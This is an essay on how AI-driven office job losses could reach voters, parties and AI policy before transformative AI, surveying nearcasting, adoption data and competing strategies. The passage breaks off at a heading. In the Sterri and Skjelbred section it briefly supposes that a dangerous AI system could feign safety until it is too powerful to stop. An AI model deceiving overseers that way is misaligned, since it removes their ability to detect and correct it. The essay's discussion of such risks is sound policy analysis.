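# Job Losses, Voters and AI Policy in the Years Before Transformative AI

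## How job losses reach AI policy

Artificial intelligence (AI) may put many office workers out of work, or be blamed for doing so, before it becomes transformative, meaning powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Much of researchers' planning for transformative AI concerns the choices that frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models, will face when it is close, such as how long to test a system or whether to hold it back. Governments set some of the terms for these choices, and in democracies voters choose the governments. If job losses come first and voters are angry about them, developers may reach this critical period under different laws and taxes from today's, and with less public trust.

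### Nearcasting

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave the name "nearcasting" to trying to answer strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. He adapted the word from "nowcasting", in which an election forecaster asks who would win if people voted today, which is easier to answer than who will win on the actual date.

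Karnofsky believed that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history, yet he found it hard to say what anyone should do, because many actions that would help if events unfolded one way would do harm if they unfolded another way. For example, someone who fears careless development wants everybody to slow down, while someone who fears that the wrong country or company will develop advanced AI first may want a favored developer to hurry.

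A nearcast narrows the question by holding the background fixed. It gives planners a concrete starting picture, which they can adjust for each way they expect the future to differ. It also focuses them on the case where transformative AI comes soon, when the world will have changed least and people will have the least time to react. Planners can repeat the exercise as the world changes and compare the resulting advice. Karnofsky did not consider this a good feedback loop, but the field has few feedback loops of any kind.

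His own nearcast follows an imaginary company, Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma can delay deployment for safety reasons by six to 24 months without a competitor deploying a similar but less safe system in that time. AI already has many commercial uses and perhaps a substantial effect on the economy, but economic growth is not yet "explosive", which he defined as above 30% a year, and little else has changed.

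Karnofsky acknowledged that people are arguably bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and he expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects afterwards. He also noted that his scenario, a world like today's with transformative AI a year away, implies a very abrupt transition, and he called this a key way in which reality would probably differ. In a footnote more relevant to jobs, he said he trusted predictions about what technology will make possible more than predictions about which products people will widely use. His example of the harder kind was the self-driving car, whose spread depends on regulators and economics as well as engineers. The spread of AI through offices is similarly hard to predict, and the public's reaction to it is even harder to predict.

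Conditions today also differ from those in 2022. A planner making a nearcast now has to start from a country where AI is already an ordinary, though unevenly used, part of office work.

### AI at work in December 2026

The best AI systems can carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, and in software they often complete work that would take a skilled programmer a day. But *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that only 25.0% of US establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to use it within six months, based on the latest Census Bureau survey. In August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI at work daily, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

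Half of employees use AI but only a quarter of workplaces do, mostly because most firms are small while most employees work for large ones. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, reports that about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56.2% of workers. Large firms also use AI the most. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six rounds of the Census survey up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI.

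Trends in firms' AI use are harder to measure than levels because the Census Bureau has changed its survey question twice. Until November 2025 it asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then widened the question to any business function, and reported use jumped. In October 2026, after an executive order, it began to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Whether the new name affects firms' answers is unknown.

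### Exposure, displacement and attribution

People arguing about AI and jobs often fail to distinguish between what AI could do, what it has done to employment, and what people say it has done. A hypothetical insurer helps show the differences.

Suppose the insurer employs 200 junior claims staff. They read claim forms, check them against policies, write to customers and sometimes talk to people whose houses have just burned down. If AI could do 60% of these tasks, the job's exposure is 60%. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do, whether or not the employer uses AI.

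The insurer does buy one, and it dismisses nobody. Forty junior staff leave each year, for promotion or for other jobs, and the company stops replacing them. After two years, its junior staff has fallen from 200 to 120. Displacement is the loss of existing jobs, or of openings that employers would otherwise have filled, because machines do the work. Measuring it requires knowing what the insurer would have done without AI. If business was slack and it would have hired only 25 people a year anyway, then AI displaced 50 jobs over the two years. That is fewer than the 80 posts that disappeared, and far fewer than the 120 found by mistakenly taking 60% of 200. Nobody outside the company can observe how many people it would have hired, and the managers may not know either.

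A job loss is attributed to AI when an employer, a journalist, a voter or a statistician names AI as the cause, rightly or wrongly. In the insurer's case, that may never happen. The 50 people who would have been hired have no way of knowing it. A company that lays nobody off files no WARN notice, the advance warning of a mass layoff that US federal law and some state laws require of larger employers. The insurer would also be missing from the best-known private tallies. The Goldman Sachs count of AI layoffs includes only cuts that a company announced and attributed to AI, so, as Lichtenberg explains, it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink by attrition.

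People can also attribute more job losses to AI than it causes. If a rival insurer dismisses 50 people because it has lost customers, but tells its investors that AI has made it more efficient, the newspapers will report 50 jobs lost to AI even though AI replaced none of those workers.

### The chain from capability to policy

For job losses to affect the people who build AI, a whole sequence of events has to happen:

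1. AI becomes able to do a task.
2. Firms adopt it for that task.
3. Employers cut jobs, or never open them.
4. Someone blames AI.
5. Voters react.
6. Parties take up the issue.
7. Laws, taxes or lost trust change the conditions under which developers work.

Cost, liability, old software or habit can keep a firm from adopting a capable AI system. A firm that buys one may also hardly use it. Gallup found that 49% of employees said their organization had integrated AI, while 32% used it at least a few times a week. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 33.9% of finance and insurance businesses used AI in early May, compared with 19.8% of businesses nationally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 57% of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and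 marketing. An insurer could therefore count as an adopter without using AI to handle claims.

**From adoption to lost jobs.** Most firms that use AI have so far used it alongside their staff. In the same Census data, 66% of users relied on AI only to augment tasks, and 2% of firms made AI-related cuts in employment. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, nine in ten of whom reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Both surveys predate most of 2026, however, and the executives expected AI to cut employment at their own firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a 0.5% rise.

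The Census paper also suggests when AI adoption leads to job cuts. Firms that used AI in more functions and invested in changing their operations were more likely to report falling employment. After accounting for those two factors, the paper found no significant link between headcount and individual workers' use of AI for their own tasks. This is a correlation, but it makes sense because an hour saved here and there doesn't add up to a whole job that a manager can cut. The savings are also very uneven. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 38,375 US adults, found that 9% of workers accounted for more than half of all the hours that AI saved.

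*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg 2026) collects several other reasons jobs may survive. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks that as the core tasks of a job shrink, the checking and supervision around them grow. The political writer Richard Hanania thinks managers keep people on for reasons unrelated to output, such as having someone to share the blame. Goldman Sachs economists expect job losses to be delayed, not avoided. Their colleague Joseph Briggs found that automation disrupts employment little while the economy is healthy and much more in downturns. The share of Americans in routine jobs fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover after them. On that view, a quiet labor market is a poor guide to job losses in the next recession.

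**From lost jobs to blame.** Employers have their own reasons for naming AI or keeping quiet about it, and these can change faster than the technology. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tallies announced job cuts, found that employers cited AI for about 40% of cuts in May 2026 but very few by October, though AI had not become less capable in between. It is also unclear which cuts to attribute to AI. Andy Challenger of the same firm argued in April that, whether or not AI replaces a given job, the money for that job is going to AI. A worker dismissed so that the company can afford data centers has some grounds for blaming AI, even though no machine does that worker's job.

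**From blame to votes.** Far more people fear losing a job than lose one. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reported a Gallup poll in which 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. Whether this worry changes votes depends on salience, the weight voters and politicians give an issue compared with others. A worker who fears AI may still vote on prices, abortion or party loyalty. The recruits the insurer never hired are an especially weak constituency because they are scattered, they never worked together, and most of them have probably found something else to do.

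**From votes to parties.** Politicians may ignore an issue if their donors and voters disagree about it, or if the other party already takes the same position. They may also treat it as part of an older dispute. If a party responds to anger about lost office jobs by campaigning against immigration or foreign trade, the campaign will barely affect AI developers.

New policy on job losses does not necessarily affect how AI is built. Compensation, such as unemployment benefits or a basic income, makes up for losses after they occur and leaves developers free to train and release the same models. Restriction limits or slows the building or use of AI, but some restrictions fall mainly on the companies that use it. For example, a rule that a human must approve every rejected insurance claim constrains the insurer much more than the developer. A token tax, charged on the units of text or data that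 a model processes, would make AI more expensive to use and could also pay for compensation. Losing public trust can hinder developers even without a new law. A developer that the public dislikes may struggle to get permission for a data center, or to persuade anyone when it warns that a model is dangerous.

In Karnofsky's scenario, such changes would affect the six to 24 months that Magma can wait. A restriction on every developer might lengthen that period, and a tax on Magma but not on its foreign competitors might shorten it.

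Multiplying the probabilities of the six transitions could greatly understate the chance that AI policy changes because of jobs. If each transition had an 80% chance of holding, and they were independent, the whole chain would hold about 26% of the time. But the transitions are not independent. A recession, for example, could lead employers to cut staff and voters to care more about jobs in the same few months. The chain can also start partway through, since people can blame AI for losses it did not cause, and politicians can campaign on losses that have not happened yet.

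Delays can also keep job losses from influencing AI policy in time. The insurer took two years to shrink by attrition, elections come at fixed intervals, and legislatures are slow. Once AI does most AI research, its capabilities may rise very rapidly, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. A law still in committee at that point might take effect after developers had made the choices that mattered most.

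## Four views of what job losses will do to AI policy

People who plan for transformative AI disagree about how much attention to give this chain. Some would set it aside and plan around politics as it stands. Others expect job losses to dominate the politics of AI, but disagree about how AI safety advocates should respond. Some of them want to keep delicate proposals out of the fight over jobs, while others want to join it on the workers' side. These positions overlap. For example, Anton Leicht, a researcher who writes about the politics of AI, has argued both that job losses could dominate AI policy and that safety advocates should not try to use the public's anger to advance their goals.

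### Plan on politics as it stands

Karnofsky held politics fixed to make a hard question manageable. The same assumption can also rest on a prediction about how AI will develop. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, explains the reasoning behind that prediction and then disputes it. The paper argues that planners should ask which big change AI will bring first, because early changes affect who holds power and what tools people have when later ones arrive.

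In what Forethought calls a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough triggers an intelligence explosion. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can do, then arrives in a world much like today's, with the same institutions making the big decisions. Planners who expect this should prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown to extend the critical period. They can leave most other problems until superintelligent AI can help.

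On the "turbocharged economy" path, AI systems take on larger and larger tasks and drive growth in many industries, while research speeds up but still needs people. Companies learn by trial and error how to handle AI agents, systems that carry out whole tasks by themselves. Some people become billionaires and large numbers lose their jobs. An intelligence explosion begins only after all this. By then AI is a much bigger political issue than it was in 2025, and quite different groups may be in power. Forethought thinks the result could be a richer society that knows more about AI and will spend more on safety, or a country in turmoil, with a growing class of unemployed people and a small elite making the key decisions out of public view.

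After a silent run-up, the leaders of Magma, the company in Karnofsky's scenario, would be explaining the danger to officials who had given AI little thought. After a turbocharged run-up, they might face a government that had won office by promising to protect people from companies like Magma. That government might be quicker to order a delay, and less inclined to believe Magma's explanation of why it was needed.

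Two beliefs could justify planning for the silent path anyway. One is that progress toward AGI will be so fast or abrupt that other uses of AI will have no time to spread and change the world. The other is that each hour spent preparing for this path now should count for more. If the explosion comes before AI has visibly changed the world, few other people will have prepared for it, the stakes will be enormous and the political background will be fairly predictable.

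Forethought finds neither belief convincing. Its researchers think that present systems are close to ones that could transform parts of society, and that technology seldom advances in great jumps, so systems short of AGI should be able to cause a lot of change. Businesses may adopt a new technology slowly for years and then quickly once its quality passes some level. As for leverage, only people today can shape the earliest changes. Many more people will probably work on the later ones, and AI may eventually do so much of that work that it far outweighs anything written now. Forethought concludes that focusing on the silent path isn't clearly wrong, but that the path gets too much attention, partly because it is easier to picture than a world that AI has already changed.

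The adoption figures give the silent path somewhat more support than this suggests. AI can do a day's worth of skilled programming, yet only a quarter of US establishments use it. If AI research is among the first work that AI fully automates, capabilities could advance far while most offices change little. But AI could become a political issue even if adoption is slow, since voters and politicians can react to a forecast. Governments would also have to order or at least permit a coordinated slowdown, so even a planner who expects a silent explosion needs some idea of what governments will want.

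The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has given a blunter reason for setting labor politics aside, which is that disputes over jobs hardly matter next to AGI and superintelligence. Leicht, in *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, calls this view dangerously mistaken. He agrees that politics is not the main challenge of AGI, but thinks it will strongly influence which policies are feasible, how fast AI develops and in what form, and therefore what kind of world results.

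### Job losses will remake AI politics

Leicht wrote that essay in early 2025, just after OpenAI had released Operator and Deep Research, two early AI agents. He assumed that agents would soon displace some workers, and he thought the jobs issue could then dominate all AI policy. His historical examples are the power loom, which set off the Luddite revolt and a broader movement that eventually produced Britain's Labour Party, and the factory automation of the 1910s and 1920s, which he links to the New Deal. Many other events came between the power loom and the Labour Party, but his main argument does not depend on the history.

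The effect of job losses on AI policy depends on what voters notice and what politicians already know how to say. People notice when they or their neighbors lose jobs, and the news regularly reports unemployment figures. Earlier shocks often hit one region or trade, so everyone else could regard them as someone else's misfortune, but AI could affect so many occupations that most people would know someone who had lost a job. People also care about job security when they vote, both for its own sake and because it affects how they see the economy. Finally, politicians have long campaigned on jobs, so a candidate can do so without having thought about AI.

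Once AI job losses make national headlines, Leicht expects politicians to turn to policies they have already prepared, such as job guarantees, oversight rules that hamper adoption, or outright bans on using AI for certain tasks. They could also withdraw fast permits, support for new power supplies and public partnerships. Losing this help would matter most to frontier developers, because it would slow AI development without requiring a law about AI. Leicht thinks parties might try this even before large job losses appear.

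He saw a small preview of this in January 2025, when OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank went to the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in computing. The executives promised drastic advances in science and productivity, and reporters repeatedly asked about jobs. President Trump said the project would create American jobs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not contradict him, although he has long expected AI to disrupt work so severely that society will need a new social contract and a basic income.

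Leicht thinks this unspoken disagreement could split the American right. Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement won partly on economic populism, and it cannot easily preside over mass layoffs. Its allies in the "tech right", such as Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks, want AI to advance as fast as possible, and some consider slowing it down unconscionable. The two groups already fought in December 2024 over H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreigners. Much of the MAGA side was willing to give up some growth to protect American workers, but the tech right wanted to keep its supply of engineers even if that annoyed voters. The tech right came out somewhat ahead, though Leicht doubts that the matter is settled.

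Democrats may want the issue too. In *AI & Jobs: Politics without Policy*, Leicht suggested that both parties could use it as a wedge issue, one that splits the electorate with most voters on the party's own side. Democrats could blame job losses on the Republicans' friends in Silicon Valley, and Republicans could add AI to the list of global and technological forces from which they promise to protect workers. In *AI & Jobs: Enter Populism?* he went further and said that either party could end up for or against AI. That forecast is honest but hard to test, because almost any election result would fit it.

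In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 Free Systems essay, the political scientist Andy Hall distinguishes anxiety about AI from backlash against it. Anxiety is negative feeling, while backlash includes concrete demands for policies that punish somebody. Hall says the path from anxiety to backlash is long in American politics.

Hall found plenty of anxiety but almost no backlash. AI was not among the 20 issues that Americans rated most important, and when a Fox News poll asked people to name the most important issue in their own words, at most 1% named AI. Hall also collected three years of AI bills from state legislatures. Most dealt with near-term matters such as child safety and schools. The labor bills were modest and mainly limited how employers could use AI to monitor workers or decide whom to hire and fire. Democrats and Republicans both supported regulating AI when pollsters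 asked broad questions, but Democrats were much keener to intervene in the economy when asked about specifics.

Hall thinks anxiety could turn into backlash if unemployment clearly rises, by two percentage points or more, and AI is widely blamed. The anger would reach far beyond the people who lost jobs, because voters judge the economy partly by how people like themselves are doing. A plumber whose daughter cannot find a first office job may vote with that in mind. Hall expects the demands to include bans on AI in whole industries, a right for workers to veto automation, much heavier taxes and intervention against the AI companies.

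He also thinks the mood would differ from that of an ordinary recession. In the 1930s the financial elite suffered along with farmers and the unemployed, which helped make the New Deal possible. If AI destroys jobs while the economy grows, voters will see a boom that has left them out. This is plausible, but Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that automation displaces workers mostly in downturns. If AI's job losses came in a recession, voters would see a familiar kind of bad economy and could blame interest rates, tariffs or the president.

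Hall's own evidence is the best objection to the claim that job losses will remake AI politics. By the spring of 2026 the losses were hard to find in the national figures, and voters had other concerns. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected unemployment of only about 6% in 2030, even if AI progressed rapidly. Mowshowitz had earlier raised a more specific doubt, asking why there was so little opposition to automation in software development, where AI was already doing much of the work.

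Leicht's answer was that the programming tools of early 2025 were impressive but not yet good enough to displace people. The tools have improved so much since then that this explanation no longer works. Where programmers still aren't organizing against AI, there must be another reason, perhaps high pay, weak unions or the fact that many of them like the tools. Hall has a better answer, since he never claimed that backlash had begun. Economists' longer-run forecasts vary widely, so large losses remain possible even if few expect them. Hall would use this quiet period to improve the measurement of job losses and to draft policies that take effect only if unemployment rises, rather than have AI companies write a social contract for a public that has not asked for one. He will be wrong if unemployment jumps and people blame AI, but politics carries on as before.

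### Keep safety policy away from the noise

Leicht thinks that if jobs do become the main AI issue, the attention would more likely hurt safety advocates than help them. In his early essay, he worried that jobs would crowd out their concerns. The first question at every press conference on AI would be about jobs, and any proposal without an obvious connection to them would struggle to get a headline or a sponsor in Congress.

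In *Seductive Salience*, a later essay from 2026, Leicht worries that public attention will distort AI policy. He says that once an aspect of AI becomes highly salient, its politics becomes volatile and detached from the merits of the policies. He argues that voters will blame AI for unemployment whatever the cause, and that whether they then want action on AI will depend on how they feel about prices, the president and the direction of the country, none of which anyone in AI policy can control.

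Leicht does not expect the public to form an accurate picture over time. The benefits of a general-purpose technology are spread thinly across the economy, so people don't credit AI when their pension fund grows slightly, but layoffs at a particular company make the news. The risks that worry him most, such as help with biological or computer attacks and models that act unpredictably, may stay invisible until something goes badly wrong. Many critics of AI also believe that it doesn't really work, which makes them poor allies for people who fear that it will soon be too capable.

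Politicians add to the distortion by fitting AI into whatever they were already fighting for. Leicht's main example is Senator Bernie Sanders, who has opposed corporate power throughout his career and became an advocate of pausing AI. Leicht considers his bill incoherent. Safety advocates helped interest Sanders in AI, and Leicht admits that this sounds a lot like success. But he thinks whether the effort succeeds will depend much more on what Americans think of democratic socialism than on anything about AI.

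The same thing can happen to labor policy. In *AI & Jobs: Politics without Policy*, Leicht reviewed the remedies then available and found none that an ordinary politician would happily introduce right away. A basic income would replace wages but not the bargaining power that comes with being needed, and a majority of Americans opposed it in 2020. Few voters would see the point of receiving a share of computing power. Barriers to adoption would give way under competition from firms and countries without them. If experts have nothing better, he expects politicians to reuse their existing proposals, with union allies copying the rules against automation in ports, trust-busters proposing to break up technology companies, and tariff supporters proposing more tariffs.

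Leicht's advice depends on the kind of policy. Some issues will attract public attention whatever anyone does, and some policies, such as large-scale redistribution, cannot pass without public pressure. In these cases, he recommends preparing good proposals in advance and giving them to the politicians who will later need them. Other policies, including frontier safety regulation and international treaties, need precision because a clumsy version can do the opposite of what was intended. For instance, a heavy-handed rule against releasing powerful models could leave developers using them privately, where the public has even less say. Leicht thinks such policies should stay out of public attention for as long as possible, and that the advocates and companies that spend money on politics should use some of it to keep politicians talking about other things.

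Leicht admits that his proposal would delay the public's say on a matter that may affect everyone, and he says this concern keeps him up at night. He replies that elected representatives are entitled to try to work out a solution during their terms, after which voters can judge the result. He asks for a quiet period until at least the next presidential election, and he is confident that the public will get its turn.

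The reply is reasonable for a year or two of committee work. It is weaker if an intelligence explosion might come in the same period, because voters would then be judging decisions that nobody could reverse. Quiet safety laws may also be easy for a later Congress to repeal, because voters who don't know about a law are unlikely to defend it.

Regulation advocates have a more practical complaint: AI companies spend heavily to block any rules, so public anger is the only way left to get them. Leicht grants that this reaction is rational, and his answer is mainly to the companies. He argues that refusing modest rules now invites much harsher ones later, so a sensible firm would compromise while it can. He wants advocates to use the coming populism as a threat without hastening it. But the threat works only if companies believe it, and it is hard to see why they would while the people making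 it are also trying to keep the public calm.

Leicht concedes that loud coalitions are good at stopping things. In 2025, groups that agreed on little else fought a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and 99 senators voted to strike it. The groups disagreed again as soon as they had to consider what to do instead. This supports his claim that attention helps more with blocking policy than with writing it, which is not a drawback for people who want to stop AI research.

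### Ally with workers

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that protecting workers is already part of AI safety, so an alliance would only recognize what the two causes have in common. People influence their societies by voting, buying things and doing work that institutions cannot run without. Replacing that work weakens all three kinds of influence. An economy that concentrates wealth, erodes skills and makes careers insecure could also become unstable enough to end in catastrophe, even if no AI system ever rebels.

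The obvious objection is that there are few safety researchers, and they should work on the dangers with the highest stakes, such as engineered pandemics or rogue AI. Hazra and colleagues reply that a catastrophe can build up gradually as well as suddenly, and that people are bad at judging distant catastrophic risks, so it is unwise for the whole field to focus on them. That is a good reason for some researchers to work on jobs, but it doesn't show that a specialist in, say, detecting deception by AI systems should switch.

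They mostly want better unemployment insurance, retraining, payment for creators whose work trains AI, and worker representation wherever governments make AI policy. They doubt that slowing AI would work, because development would move to other countries. They also favor open models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, as a check on the largest companies. Many safety researchers worry about open models because users can remove the safeguards. People who share an interest in workers' welfare may therefore still disagree about how companies should release AI.

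Other supporters of an alliance argue that the AI safety movement needs more political power. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes a March protest outside the offices of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The organizers wanted to stop the AI race and drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them men. Alex McCoy, who builds coalitions on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that the safety movement will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with groups that already have power. Those groups will turn out over jobs, children, surveillance and data centers. McCoy traces all these concerns to a set of billionaires whom nobody can hold to account, and he thinks people who fear human extinction are fighting the same problem.

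The essay describes an imaginary Ohio family as an example of the people such an alliance could reach. The father is uneasy about new AI rules at his office, a company is building a data center behind the local school, a teenager spends hours with a chatbot, and a daughter is thinking of leaving college for construction work. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that tries to explain extinction risk to ordinary people, wants safety advocates to actively take up all of these worries.

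Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), predicts that such a coalition would soon forget why safety advocates had built it. Movements hold together around fixed demands, but good safety policy keeps changing. A movement that had formed around pausing at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, would now have a useless slogan. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits without losing their followers, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. More popular related causes, such as anger at corporations, would gradually take over the movement. If it then came out that safety donors had paid to start it, politicians could dismiss even sincere public concern as artificial.

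Transformer answers that extinction already ranks last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group that the research group Seismic polled in 2025, so it may need other causes to get onto the agenda at all. This only partly answers Leicht's objection. Safety advocates have had more influence than one would expect from the polls because officials take their experts seriously, and Leicht thinks the advocates would be risking that credibility.

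But the two sides are closer than they sound. Leicht favors narrow groups that can credibly speak for particular people, and he lists labor among the promising subjects. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that some safety advocates go to union meetings, churches and town halls and talk to people as equals. A union that forms its own view of AI and sometimes works with safety organizations would satisfy much of both positions, though the two sides would still disagree about who leads and who pays.

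### Use the unrest to stop AI research

The philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred make the most radical case for an alliance. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, they look for a way to win a lasting ban on research into advanced AI. They start from a suggestion by three other philosophers, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, that people who want a ban should be ready to exploit an AI accident as a warning shot.

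Sterri and Skjelbred see several problems with waiting for an accident. A small accident looks like a glitch that engineers can fix, and a huge one may come too late. There may be no accident at all, because a dangerous system could pretend to be safe until it was powerful enough to stop. Mass unemployment, they argue, is harder to explain away. It would bring in unions, and perhaps small businesses and employers' organizations that feared ruin, and labor movements could press governments in many countries at the same time. Workers would demand a freeze on AI to save their jobs, and the freeze would also protect humanity from extinction.

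The argument requires automation to be fast. When displacement is gradual, new jobs appear, governments ease discontent with small concessions, and workers who lose out are likely to think they should have retrained. A sudden shock gives people a common enemy. It may also persuade them that retraining is pointless, since AI could automate the next job before they have learned to do it.

Sterri and Skjelbred conclude from this that, in the short run, safety advocates might have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, including labor protections and a basic income, because workers "need to feel the pain" before they will act. They call this strategy ethically dubious at the least, but defend it as less bad than letting accidents happen, arguing that societies normally allow firms to replace workers with machines and that automation has made almost everyone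 richer in the long run.

Sterri and Skjelbred also acknowledge dangers. Unemployed people with technical training might turn to violence, with help from AI. A frightened electorate might choose an authoritarian government, which would be less likely to cooperate with other countries on a ban. The plan could also defeat itself, because workers are unlikely to follow an organization that helped automate their jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred imagine some safety advocates speeding up automation while others organize the backlash, and they leave open whether this could work without becoming public. That seems very unlikely, and a movement that would collapse if its members learned its strategy is a poor basis for a ban that has to last for decades.

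Instead of accelerating automation, one could campaign alongside workers now to slow it. Sterri and Skjelbred reject this because they doubt that workers will mobilize before they feel threatened, and because a ban on using AI would not stop research. Investors could keep funding stronger models while they waited for the ban to fail, and the models' release would then be far more abrupt.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered them in the same journal in December 2025. They deny ever proposing to cause or permit accidents, and they know of no good example of a society that permanently banned automation in some field because of labor unrest. They note that the Luddites failed, and they offer New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own gasoline, as the nearest case of success. They also point out that angry workers in the United States have little influence on Chinese AI policy,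 and that a country that stayed out of a ban could expect much faster economic growth. Rapid automation would also make AI harder to remove, because so much of the economy would soon depend on it.

The historical objection is less damaging than it looks. Cappelen and colleagues find that unrest tends to cause temporary delays, but Sterri and Skjelbred count a temporary moratorium that gives safety researchers more time as a "ban". For a company like Magma, which can wait two years at most, an extra year would be a lot of time. The international objection is more serious, because a delay in one country could use up the lead of that country's most careful developer.

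Sterri and Skjelbred also consider whether the backlash might come too late, with AI becoming dangerous in the laboratory before many people have lost their jobs to it. They reply that frontier models are extremely expensive and investors want profits, so companies must sell each generation of AI before they can pay for the next. Rapid automation should therefore come before the most dangerous systems. But a company can earn a lot by selling AI to firms that keep all their staff, which is how most users have worked with it so far. Investors can also fund companies because they expect automation later. The need for revenue makes it likely that AI will be widely used before it is extremely dangerous, but wide use alone is not enough to start a revolt.

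### The actors' union and SB 1047

Organized labor and AI safety advocates already tried an alliance in California in 2024, over Senate Bill 1047. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, addressed disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure and the development of biological weapons, and would not have protected jobs. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) reports that it would have required developers of advanced models to share their safety plans with the state's attorney general and be able to shut the models down. The attorney general could have held developers liable for harm.

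SAG-AFTRA, the union of film and television performers, supported it all the same. Its members had gone on strike the year before, partly over AI, and had won a rule requiring studios to get a performer's informed consent before making a digital copy. The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) published the union's letter to Governor Gavin Newsom. In it, the union discussed the bill's safeguards against cyberattacks and bioweapons, then explained its own interest by pointing to fake pornography and the theft of performers' likenesses. The Service Employees International Union, with nearly two million members, also backed the bill. So did the National Organization for Women, whose president saw it as part of a broader effort to hold large technology companies to account.

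More than 125 people from the entertainment industry, including SAG-AFTRA's president and chief negotiator, signed another letter. According to the Los Angeles Times, they thanked Newsom for bills he had signed the week before, which gave actors more control over their digital likenesses, and urged him to sign SB 1047 too because it was "about protecting everyone". Google, Meta, OpenAI and several leading Democrats in Congress opposed SB 1047. Newsom vetoed it a few days later.

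So unions will sometimes publicly support a law about catastrophes, even one that does nothing about their members' main complaint. This counts against the fear that workers would insist on dropping extinction from the agenda. But SAG-AFTRA gave up little by supporting the safety bill, because it had already won its own protections and did not have to trade them away. The episode is also weak evidence of how an alliance would fare amid mass unemployment. The actors were worried about future losses, and they had a strong union, a recent strike and famous members, which hardly any claims clerks or junior accountants have.

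A different coalition backed the bill's successor, SB 53, which required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and which protected whistleblowers. In September 2025 the youth-led advocacy group Encode and 22 other organizations wrote to Newsom in favor of it. Most signatories (Encode, 2025) were groups concerned with children, young people and the conduct of technology companies. They compared AI to social media and did not mention jobs. No union signed the letter, though unions may have supported the bill separately. Newsom signed SB 53 into law the same month. It asked much less of developers than SB 1047 had, and it followed recommendations from a panel that Newsom himself had set up, so its contents probably mattered more than its allies. Still, it shows that a safety law can pass in California when its most visible supporters are parents rather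 than workers.

### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as whether anyone may let workers suffer to make a ban more likely. Much of the rest is about facts, starting with whether employers are cutting jobs because of AI or leaving posts unfilled. The backlash Hall describes requires job losses that show up in the unemployment rate. Sterri and Skjelbred's argument requires losses that come fast and in many countries. The volatile politics Leicht describes requires only a weak economy and a story about AI. If the labor market stays stable and that story never catches on, planning around today's politics looks better than its critics admit.

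Voters may react to their own job loss, to a neighbor's, or only to what they read. How they react matters too, because safety advocates gain little from an alliance with workers if displaced people mostly stop voting or vote for someone who promises tariffs.

Angry voters may still not get laws that affect how companies build AI. Hazra and colleagues would count generous unemployment insurance as a success for AI safety. Sterri and Skjelbred would see it as a setback, because it would calm people down while the research continued. Leicht would ask whether any restriction that passed was precise enough to help. Past bills, votes and taxes can show which of these outcomes is most common.

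All of it also has to happen before an intelligence explosion. If the explosion is ten years away, even a slow legislature could pass several AI laws and fix the bad ones. If it comes before November 2028, it will precede the next US presidential election.

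## Is AI already costing white-collar jobs?

AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people into some office jobs. There is little sign so far that it has caused many layoffs, and nobody knows how many job losses it has caused in total.

The overall US job market shows no sign of a crisis. ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026) reports that employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month in 2026, up from 9,700 a month in 2025, and that forecasters expected unemployment to stay at 4.1% in November. But office employment could be shrinking while total employment grows. The main office sectors (finance, information, and professional and business services) produce more than 40% of US output with about 20% of the country's workers, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026).

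### What employers announce

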